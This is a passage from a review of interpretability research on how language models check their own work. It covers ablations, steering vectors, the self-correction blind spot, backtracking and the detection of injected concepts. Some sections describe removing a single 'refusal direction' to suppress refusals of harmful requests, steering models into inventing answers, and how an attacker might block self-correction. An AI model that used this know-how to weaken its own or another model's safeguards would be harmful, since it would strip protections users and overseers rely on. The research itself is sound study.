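McGrath and colleagues warn that, because of self-repair, a component can matter even if removing it has little effect. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models (2026)* illustrates this with three groups of heads used in logical reasoning. On a broad knowledge test, removing any one group from Qwen3-8B or Phi-4 did about as little harm as removing random heads. On artificial logic problems, removing all three groups together reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero in every model. The contrast isn't exact because the results come from different tests, but someone who had removed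 only one group might have concluded that its heads were unimportant.

A large effect can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching (2026)*, models with selected attention heads removed still produced text that resembled reasoning but sometimes never reached the phrase "The answer is". Removing these heads could also disrupt arithmetic or make a model confuse the worked example with the question. A model that never finishes may therefore have lost something other than its self-check. Lee and colleagues' result is clearer on this point because the model explicitly labelled correct solutions as wrong.

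Setting a component to zero can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so the neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the unit to 0 pushes it past the value for "false", to λ = −2 on the scale above. The model then receives an exaggerated signal that the statement is false, when the experimenter meant to send none. Lee and colleagues set their heads' outputs to zero, so some of the effect they found could have come from such a signal. Replacing each head's output with its average would help test this.

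Researchers call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs that behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of the field, notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish because many behaviours use several redundant pathways. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found critical parts of a check, and removing other sets of heads they identified can also break it. They also didn't compare self-checking with other abilities, which would be needed to show that it is unusually fragile. Such a comparison would be more informative in a general model, such as Llama-3.3-70B, from which McKenzie and colleagues removed features linked to self-correction.

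### Admitting ignorance

Before it writes anything, a model can also check whether it knows enough to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) looked for such a check with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a long list. The study sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether a model knew facts about them. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

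They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often, but removing the "unknown" direction from the weights made it decline much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The near-total rate of declining doesn't show that self-checking improved. The altered model also declined a question about a well-known basketball player, so it was expressing more doubt without directing it at the right questions. The "unknown" feature also weakens the attention of heads that retrieve facts about a name, so strengthening it may damage the model's recall. The push was about twice as large as the model's typical activations, which is a forceful way to enable caution.

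Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining to answer is the default and features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had a similar effect. The same failure can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

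Going the other way was harder in this model. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan, and suppressing the "known answer" features only sometimes produced a hint of uncertainty. The asymmetry therefore differs between the two models:

| Change | Gemma 2 2B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen "unknown" | Declines almost always | Still answers about Jordan |
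| Strengthen "known" | Declines slightly less | Invents an answer about Batkin |
| Weaken "unknown" or "can't answer" | Declines much less | Invents an answer about Batkin |

The Gemma experiment counted responses to 100 questions, while the Claude results are case studies with different features and strengths. Because the tests weren't equivalent, they don't establish a general rule about whether disabling self-checking is easier than enabling it.

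The effect of removing a component depends on the model's default behaviour. If a model declines to answer by default, damage to the features that recognise familiar names should make it too cautious, while damage to the "can't answer" features makes it guess too readily. The puzzle model may work similarly. Its three heads seem to supply evidence that an attempt has reached the target, and without that evidence the model defaults to "not". Removing part of its check made it reject everything, whereas a model that accepted its answers by default might have accepted everything.

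Training sets these defaults. A model trained only to predict text will usually guess, because it must always produce some continuation, and later training teaches it to decline. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma before its chat training, and the same features controlled whether it declined to answer afterwards. The later training apparently connected an existing signal to a new response, which is probably much easier than building a detector for missing knowledge from scratch.

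It is debatable how much self-knowledge this involves. Whether a name is familiar depends on what the model has learned, but the features may respond only to that familiarity and not to whether the model can answer the particular question. Consistent with this, models invent answers about people whose names they merely recognise. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that these features may be specific to recalling facts.

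### Refusing harmful requests

Refusing harmful requests is the best-known behaviour that depends on a small part of a model's activations. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in two models that removing a single direction was enough to suppress these refusals, and adding it was enough to produce them (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*). Even five directions didn't fully control refusals in other contexts, such as when an instruction told the model to refuse everything.

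Refusal depends mainly on what the user has asked for, whereas checking an answer requires information about that answer, such as whether it matches a target or contradicts an earlier step. Wang and colleagues found the safety direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, before the model had written an answer. A model could therefore lose one ability and keep the other, for example by answering dangerous requests while still noticing every arithmetic mistake. Some researchers have removed refusal directions in tests of introspection, which makes sense only if refusal and introspection can be separated. Refusal is easy to remove, which shows that training can leave an important behaviour dependent on one direction, but researchers would have to test separately whether this is true of self-checking.

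## Pushing language models to check more

Removing part of a network can show what a check depends on, but not what it would take to strengthen the check. To learn that, researchers add something to a model, such as a word, a vector or some training. In several models, adding a single word is enough to start corrections. In one small model, none of the vectors researchers tried reliably improved its answers.

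### One word and the blind spot

Tsui planted errors in three sets of problems. The first contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second contains 1,313 school maths problems for which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, inserted a mistake into a correct solution. The third contains 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made. If a model never corrects these errors when they come from the user, Tsui sets its blind spot to 0, because there is no evidence that it could have corrected its own. The table gives the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

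| | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

For school maths, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 0.79, and "Wait" lowers it to 0.10. The headline figure of 89.3% is therefore the reduction in the gap between the two conditions, not the share of errors corrected. On the harder problems, "Wait" still left half of the errors uncorrected.

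Every reply in these tests contained an error, so the tests can't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. This limitation matters most for accurate models, which give more right answers.

Besides who made the error, the two conditions differ in what the model has to do next. After a user's message it has to begin a new reply, but after its own error it can stop, as it did after "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences.

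"Wait" may therefore work partly by keeping the model writing. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave two small models maths problems followed by a flawed solution and one extra word. With "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer 36.0% of the time and Gemma3-4B 58.7%. With neutral symbols such as "#", they averaged 29.5% and 33.5% respectively. But "Then" raised Qwen to 46.2% and "Furthermore" raised Gemma to 58.8%, though neither word expresses doubt. The scoring also favoured longer responses, since it accepted any that contained the correct number.

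#### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors are convenient because the model can often solve the problem, but it has already failed once at the problems where it made its own errors. When Tsui presented Llama-3.1-8B with 274 of its own uncorrected maths errors as if a user had made them, the model corrected 9.9%, compared with 65.2% of the planted school maths errors under the same conditions. With the two sets of competition problems left out, it still corrected only 12.4% of its own errors.

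Models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of their errors across all such tests. This is a lower bound, because a model might catch more under another prompt. Tsui tested these errors only as messages from a user, so the effect of "Wait" on them is unknown.

### Moving an error to the user's side

The error is worded identically in both conditions, so Tsui could isolate how a model represents whose error it is. The "conversational-role direction" is the difference between the two conditions' average activations at the last token of the error. Subtracting it from the activations at that token, in one layer, makes the model represent its own error more like a user's.

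The table shows the share of errors the model corrected when the push had a strength of 3. The opposite push should make the error look even more like the model's own. The random push has the same size but no chosen meaning.

| | No push | Towards user | Opposite | Random | Error really from user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 1.9% | 25.8% | 0% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
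| Llama-3.1-8B, harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 19.0% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Tsui computed the direction on school maths alone, so its effect on the other problems suggests that it isn't specific to one kind of question. But pushing along it recovers only part of the difference, and stronger pushes are unreliable. At a strength of 5, Llama's rate on the trivial questions dropped back to 27.3%. Pushing in the opposite direction also raised Qwen's rate on school maths.

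These results don't show that lowering self-correction is generally easier than raising it. On Qwen's school maths problems, the push towards the user raised the self-correction rate by 12.4 percentage points and the opposite push lowered it by 2.7. Llama corrected too few maths errors for a fair comparison. Its results on the trivial questions fit the hypothesis, because a random push, which requires no knowledge of the model, stopped all corrections. But a stronger push in the same direction left the rate almost normal, at 12.2%, and random pushes did little in the other five cases.

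"Wait" works differently. It moves activations along the role direction only as much as a push of 0.09 would in Llama and 0.01 would in Qwen. These models therefore have at least two ways to start a correction, and blocking one might leave the other working.

### Training on corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. In five common collections of example replies, the median reply contains none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast because reasoning models write much longer replies, but a median of zero still leaves an ordinary model with few corrections to imitate.

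To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, going through them twice. Over 98% of the traces came from outside maths, yet the share of school maths errors that the model corrected in its own replies rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. On trivial questions, it rose from 13.6% to 61.9%. The model probably didn't learn much maths from this material, so the training seems to have made it more likely to use the ability it already had.

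Most of the improvement is real, but the 76.0% reduction in the blind spot overstates it. After training, the model also corrected fewer of the user's errors. That rate fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on school maths, and a lower rate for users' errors shrinks the blind spot even when self-correction stays the same.

The blind spot score also doesn't show how many of its own errors a model corrects. DeepSeek trained its own version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 600,000 reasoning traces. By Tsui's figures, that model's blind spot is 77% smaller than the original's, almost the same reduction as 5,306 traces achieved. But it corrects 59.9% of its school maths errors and 48.9% of the harder ones, compared with 36.3% and 23.2% for the model trained on 5,306. A little data was enough to make the model treat its own errors more like a user's, but correcting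 a large share of them took far more data.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to a model's activations and follow it as the model writes. Let J₁ be the matrix that converts a small change before the first step into the change after it, J₂ the matrix for the second step, and so on. Their product, F, describes what happens to the disturbance over T steps:

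F = J₁J₂…J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly applying F makes any disturbance fade, and if it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" starts a correction when its relative effect on the activations, κ, exceeds

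κ* = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The second claim undermines the first. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should start corrections in the same models that have a blind spot. For the Llama model in their experiments, ρ is 1.31 and the threshold is −0.13. They call the threshold "vacuous" in this range and say that such a model first needs reinforcement learning, but "Wait" worked in Tsui's models without any training. The proof has a related mistake, because its algebra shows that κ must be below the threshold but its conclusion requires κ to be above it.

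Growing disturbances also wouldn't explain why it matters whether an error comes from the user or the model. Petrova and Vejsiu treat the user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance to its activations. But in Tsui's tests, both errors are fixed text that the model reads through the same network.

The reported measurements don't resolve the theory's problems. Petrova and Vejsiu give 64.5% as the average blind spot without intervention, but that is Tsui's figure for 14 models. Their own rates for the only four language models they tested average about 36%. The role-direction and training experiments are much better evidence about what causes the blind spot.

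### Reading correctness without improving it

If a model already represents whether its reasoning is going well, strengthening that representation might improve its reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea unusually thoroughly in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They used ChainSearch, a harder version of the CountDown puzzle with six numbers, not all of which have to be used. For example, 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 can make 425 as 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each move and marks every return to an earlier position.

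They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on millions of these puzzles. It solved 71% of the test puzzles, which left enough failures to compare with successes. Because the model was small, they could look for signs of correctness in every layer and attention head, at many points in each solution.

By the end of an attempt, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could separate success from failure with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given one successful and one failed attempt, it would score the successful one higher about 94% of the time.

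Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of vector: the classifier's direction, the difference between average activations in successful and failed attempts, and a vector optimised to make correct final answers more likely. On 256 new puzzles, the average-difference vector at best corrected 5 wrong answers but made 4 right answers wrong, and the optimised vector at best corrected 5 but made 3 wrong. Using the classifier's direction in all 22 available heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. At 71% accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would be wrong without steering, so even the best vectors corrected only about 1 in 15 of them.

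They also tried reversing the vectors, changing their strength and applying them at different points. More frequent steering changed more answers, mainly for the worse. Because so few answers changed, the tests could have missed an improvement of a percentage point or two, but not a large one.

#### Why the signal gives so little control

A signal that can be read from a model's activations may be a result of good reasoning rather than its cause. If the model has just reached the target, its activations will probably reflect that, and a classifier can use them to predict success. But adding the same signal to a failed attempt doesn't change the numbers the model has already combined.

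A fixed vector also can't contain the solution to each puzzle. Suppose a model chooses between multiplying and subtracting by comparing two scores, each a weighted sum of its activations x. If d is the difference between the two sets of weights, the model multiplies when d · x is above zero. Adding a vector v changes this quantity to

d · (x + v) = d · x + d · v

The last term is the same for every puzzle. Suppose it equals 1 and d · x is −0.5 in two puzzles. The model now multiplies in both, which corrects its move if multiplying was right and makes it wrong if subtracting was right. Later layers in real networks can respond to v differently in different puzzles, but only by using information the network already has.

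This is why a fixed push can work well on Tsui's errors and badly on ChainSearch. A model that can compute 1 + 1 only has to reconsider "The answer is 3" to correct it, and reconsidering is the same change in behavior for every question. Correcting a wrong move in ChainSearch requires a different move for each puzzle.

The failure of the optimised vector is more surprising, since Gröger and colleagues improved many models by training one fixed vector per layer. Two differences may explain it. Nwadike and colleagues optimised their vector to make a correct final expression more likely after text the model had already written, but tested it while the model wrote a new solution from the start. Their model was also trained only on this puzzle, so it may already have been using nearly all its abilities, whereas a general model may have useful abilities that it doesn't apply by default.

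Nwadike and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards positions from which the target was still reachable, again without reliable success. Their example of a dead end in that test is 6 × 75 = 450, from the puzzle above, but the remaining numbers can still make 425, as 450 − 50 / (3 − 10 / 10). This may be only a slip in the example, and it doesn't affect the results for final answers.

#### A reported gain from self-belief

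Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between reading and control in larger models. They paired prompts that differed only in framing, such as telling a model that it was a maths expert or that it often made mistakes, and looked for directions that separated each pair. In Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, they could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt called for an explanation for a researcher or for a five-year-old. Steering along that direction had almost no effect, so they describe the representation as "read-only".

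Another of their directions did seem to improve reasoning. Pushing Qwen3-14B towards the expert framing raised its accuracy on school maths from 25% to 44%. This result would be important if it held up, but both scores are oddly low. A related 30-billion-parameter model scored 81% to 88% in the same experiments. Something other than weak reasoning, such as unfinished answers, may have lowered the smaller model's scores. The researchers also measure effects by comparing pushes in opposite directions, so the 25% may be the score of a model pushed towards self-doubt rather than that of the original model.

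Some of the six directions may represent little more than the prompt. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the direction for effort perfectly separated "Answer immediately" from "Take your time" after the first layer, before the model could have done much reasoning. None of the six measures whether the model notices its own mistakes.

### More backtracking, same accuracy

Making a model reconsider more often is easier than making its answers better, provided that training has already taught it to reconsider. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* shows the role of training by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek trained to reason. The researchers ran the reasoning model's text through both models and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They then calculated a steering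 vector from each model's activations.

The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means they point the same way). Either one made the reasoning model write words such as "Wait" more often but had no such effect on the original model. Training evidently connected a signal the original model already had to a new response. Pushing the model with a vector takes little compute, but it relies on training with hundreds of thousands of examples.

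The direction has little overlap with the one the model uses to output the word "Wait", so it doesn't simply make that word more likely. It is also an imperfect signal of backtracking, since it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. The researchers studied only one reasoning model and mainly counted words rather than successful corrections.

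Adding random noise to the reasoning model's activations also made it write "Wait" more often, though the chosen vector had a larger effect. A crude disturbance can therefore make a model check more often. This is another case where Fisher's picture of random change gives the wrong expectation, at least if we measure how often a model checks and not how well.

#### Doubt without better answers

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) distinguished how much models check from how much the checking helps. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on maths, science and general knowledge. The models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, but in about 87% of attempts every proposal was the same. If extra checks nearly always return to the first answer, as *First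 Try Matters* also found, they can't fix much.

Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. They calculated a direction from 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence points, then steered the model along it as it continued from a proposed answer in the middle of its reasoning. When they steered it towards confidence, the rest of its response was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and proposed 4.18 fewer answers. Steering it towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposed answers.

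Accuracy hardly changed in either direction, partly because Cheng and colleagues chose strengths that kept it close to normal. But the extra 2,511 tokens didn't noticeably improve the answers, so doubt increased checking without making it more effective.

The pushes had different strengths, so the token counts don't show which direction is easier. In a test at equal strength, which gives a better comparison, the models were easy to push both ways. Immediately after a proposed answer, the push towards doubt raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, and the push towards confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. However, half of the test points were final answers, which such a word follows only about 2% of the time, so the probability had less room to fall than to rise.

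A second direction, which separated final answers from earlier proposals, was nearly at right angles to the first. It changed backtracking about as much but hardly affected stated confidence. Someone could therefore stop a model from backtracking with almost no change in its stated confidence, so stated confidence would be a poor warning that its checks had been suppressed.

Counting written restarts can also miss revision. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations repeatedly through the same layers, without writing anything. On 260 multiple-choice questions, it settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and the new answer was right in 52% of those switches. A vector that only made "Wait" more likely would have no written reasoning to act on in such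 a model.

#### When fewer checks do harm

The small effect on accuracy depends on when steering begins. Nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer, so Cheng and colleagues also applied a weak push towards confidence from the first token. Responses became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On the 2026 AIME, a difficult maths competition, one model's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%.

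When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, that model scored 79.2%, though another model did worse with the delay. The AIME has only 30 problems, so differences this small could be chance. The overall loss may have occurred because early doubts can change how a model approaches a problem, whereas later ones mostly recheck an answer it already has. Cheng and colleagues didn't try pushing models towards doubt from the first token, when extra checking might have had the best chance of improving an answer.

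## Experiments that both weaken and strengthen the same check

A more direct way to test whether weakening a check is easier than strengthening it is to do both to the same check in the same model. Comparing damage to one system with improvement in another can't show which is easier, because the systems, tests and starting points differ. Two groups have run the more direct test on a large scale, and neither group's results show that weakening is generally easier. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding one sentence to the prompt strengthened the check much more than removing 26 features weakened it. In Gemma3-27B, researchers both weakened and strengthened the check by large amounts.

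### Recovering from a forced change of subject

McKenzie and colleagues pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic on 38 everyday questions by strengthening a randomly chosen, unrelated feature. In one example, they asked the model how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature related to body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

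The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Without steering, none of the models they tested restarted in 7,892 answers, so the restarts are a response to the steering.

To find features involved in restarting, they shuffled the model's normal answers among the questions and looked for features that responded differently to matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. They found 26. The table shows the effects of setting these features to zero, setting equally active random features to zero, and adding the instruction to get back on track.

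| | Restarted | Recovered | Restarts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 chosen features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Instruction added | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The random control covers three different sets of features and 14,450 answers, so the drop isn't just a result of removing active features. Removing the 26 features also left the quality of first attempts about the same (27.4 points, compared with 26.3). The effect is therefore fairly specific, but it is small, since about three quarters of the recoveries still occurred.

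It is also uncertain whether the drop extends to other questions. On 20 new ones, recoveries fell from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, a difference that could easily be chance. McKenzie and colleagues report reductions of 30% to 45% on these questions, but that range fits only the results of removing each of two subsets of the features separately. One subset was more active on mismatched answers, as a detector of off-topic text should be, and the other was more active on matched ones. Removing either subset lowered the recovery rate, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a monitoring circuit.

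#### One sentence did more than 26 features

The instruction nearly quadrupled the recovery rate. It required no access to the model's internals, no search for features and no training data. In this model, strengthening the check took less work than weakening it and had a larger effect.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because McKenzie and colleagues only tried instructions meant to help the model stay on topic. They tested six and reported the most effective. They point out that prompting could in principle suppress restarts too, and it might do so just as easily.

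Steering was also active in every answer, so most answers needed correcting. The experiment measures how often the check repairs bad answers, but not how often it spoils good ones. An instruction that makes a model restart four times as often might also interrupt answers that were going well.

#### More attempts, same success rate

About half of the restarts helped, whether the researchers had weakened or strengthened the check. Training a smaller model gave a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers in which it went off topic, admitted this and then answered properly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. They varied the share of these examples in the training data from 10% to 90%, and the rest were ordinary answers.

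The more corrections the model was trained on, the more often it restarted, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat, even though the training examples answered the same 38 questions. The model may have learned to imitate a restart without getting better at monitoring itself. Or the steering, which continued throughout each answer, may have limited how good a second attempt could be. Training the model while steering it might have taught it to resist the steering, but the researchers didn't do this.

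#### Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart

In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues began an unsteered model's replies with 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic text from the steered model's answers. This text was enough to make the unsteered model restart, even though nothing was disturbing its activations.

The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. The success rates are more informative. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The model can evidently complete a correction once it starts one, but continued steering spoils many of them.

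Having on-topic text to read also helps the model stay on topic after it restarts. For 447 recoveries, the researchers scored the steered model's continuations out of 100. The continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. Having on-topic text to read accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the network.

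These controls suggest that removing the 26 features did so little because the model could still read the off-topic text. To prevent such restarts altogether, an attacker would have to stop the model from restarting after it notices the off-topic text, or interfere with its ability to read its own reply, which it also needs to write coherently.

### Detecting an injected concept

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Lindsey's test of whether a model notices tampering with its activations. The test involves monitoring but no correction. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread, they recorded Gemma3-27B's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words to get a vector, which they added at layer 37 of 62.

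The model was told that half of the trials would include an injected thought, and was asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" It detected about 38% of the injections and never reported one when there was none. It always detected injected thoughts of garlic but never those of silk.

Singh and colleagues found with Llama that a model may pass this kind of test because it is sensitive to anything unusual. The test is still useful because researchers can measure hits and false alarms, and then both weaken and strengthen the mechanism.

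#### Gates that favour "no"

Macar and colleagues broke the work of each layer's small network into features and picked the 200 that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No", which they call gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which make the gate less active and allow the model to answer "Yes".

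Macar and colleagues "ablated" each gate by setting it back to the activation it has without an injection. This restores the gate's push towards "No", so the word "ablation" is confusing here. Removing the gates' contribution by setting them to zero would presumably have the opposite effect and make the model more likely to say "Yes".

Restoring the gates during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also did the reverse, giving the gates of a model with no injection the activations they would have had during one. The model then reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. The same few features could therefore lower reports by 29 percentage points or raise them by up to 25. But every report in the second case was a false alarm, so the change made the model report injections more often without making it better at detecting them.

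Restoring the gates may not have made the model worse at telling injections from normal activity either. It might instead make the model answer "No" to all sorts of questions, because in ordinary text these features respond to words that come just before "no", as in "can't say no". The false-alarm rate was already zero, so it couldn't fall to reveal such a bias. When the researchers started the reply with "Yes" and asked for the concept, the model named it 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the restoration, so some information about the injection survived. Restoring the gates during unrelated yes/no questions would test for a general bias toward "No".

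The check was much harder to disable through the features that supply its evidence. Resetting about 441,000 of these evidence carriers lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, a smaller drop than from resetting at most 200 gates. The check is highly redundant in its early stages but depends on relatively few features where the evidence is combined. The three heads that broke the puzzle model's check may have occupied a similar position.

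#### Removing refusal directions

Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse harmful requests also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal directions from Gemma, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The starting rate is lower than in the gate experiment because they used injections half as strong, as stronger ones made the altered model incoherent.

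Removing the directions improved a function, as in paradoxical facilitation in brain-damaged patients, but the model also lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The removal was also complicated, because the researchers ran 500 rounds of search to decide how strongly to remove the directions from different layers. A simpler version also helped in four other models. The best gain in detection minus false alarms ranged from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma, whereas removing random directions gave no gain in most settings.

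The model may just have become more likely to answer "Yes". Suppose the original model's false-alarm rate was 0.12%, low enough to show up as zero in a modest number of trials. Its d′ would then be −1.24 + 3.04, or 1.80. The altered model's d′ is 0.35 + 1.45, also 1.80. A lower threshold could therefore explain the whole gain. The change would still be useful to anyone who wants to catch more injections and can tolerate some false alarms.

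A separate experiment supports the idea that learned denial holds detection back. Macar and colleagues trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply affirmed that the model has some functional counterpart to internal states, and the other denied it. Detection rose in all five models, with few false alarms. Training the models instead to use emotional language made them report injections whether or not there were any.

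#### A single trained vector

The largest gain came from training one vector and adding it to Gemma's activations at layer 29 for every input. The training data had 8,000 examples across 400 concepts. Half of the examples included an injection, and every example was paired with the right answer. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points and left false alarms at zero. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 55 points.

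This is better evidence of improved discrimination than the refusal result, because false alarms didn't rise. But the vector contains only 5,376 numbers and is the same for every input, so the information about each trial must already be in the model, as with the vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report. Like "Wait", the vector brings out a latent capacity.

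#### Preference training and imitation

Macar and colleagues traced the ability to preference training, in which a model is given a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and learns to make the better one relatively more likely. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have released versions from each stage of its training. The version trained by imitation, which had learned to reproduce example replies, reported injections more often when there were none. The ability appeared only after preference training.

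To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers started from the imitation-trained version and trained it in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs of replies about ordinary subjects such as code, maths and science.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training, better and worse replies mixed up at random | +0.6 |
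| Preference training, better and worse replies swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the better replies | −13.5 |

The model learned to detect tampering only when its training contrasted good replies with worse ones. No single subject was essential. It is unclear why learning to prefer better answers about code or science would teach a model to detect tampering.

Training on the original and swapped pairs uses the same data and computing, so it comes close to a comparison with equal resources. The original pairs raised the score by 25.9 points and the swapped pairs lowered it by 10.3. But the starting model had no ability to detect injections that it could lose. Training a model that already detects injections on the swapped pairs would be a much better test.

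It is also unclear how much training the full ability takes. Similar preference training on Gemma's base version, which has no chat training, reached only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. The gates' characteristic response is also much weaker in the base version, so Google's later training seems to have developed the mechanism, not just exposed an existing one.

### Removing an answer and installing another

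The clearest gap between weakening and strengthening comes from an experiment on factual recall, not self-checking. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and tried to change the answer from Austin to another state's capital. They grouped features under labels such as "Texas" and "Austin", then weakened those for the original answer and strengthened those for the intended one. As a control, they did the same with random features outside the labelled groups, matched for number and layer.

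| | Original answer gone, labelled | Original answer gone, random | Intended answer given, labelled | Intended answer given, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0% |

Birardi and Paulo explain the gap by saying that removing "Austin" requires coverage, while installing "Sacramento" requires specificity. An intervention can remove "Austin" by disrupting enough of whatever supports that answer, in any way, but it can install "Sacramento" only if the features it strengthens represent that name. In three of the four subjects, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did.

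Every trial both suppressed and amplified features, so the experiment doesn't compare the two. The amplification was also ten times as large as the suppression. Random features may have removed the original answer mainly because amplifying them so strongly disrupted the output. The suppression also did more than switch features off, since adding −2 times a feature's contribution to the original leaves −1 times that contribution. A trial that suppressed features without amplifying any would separate the two effects.

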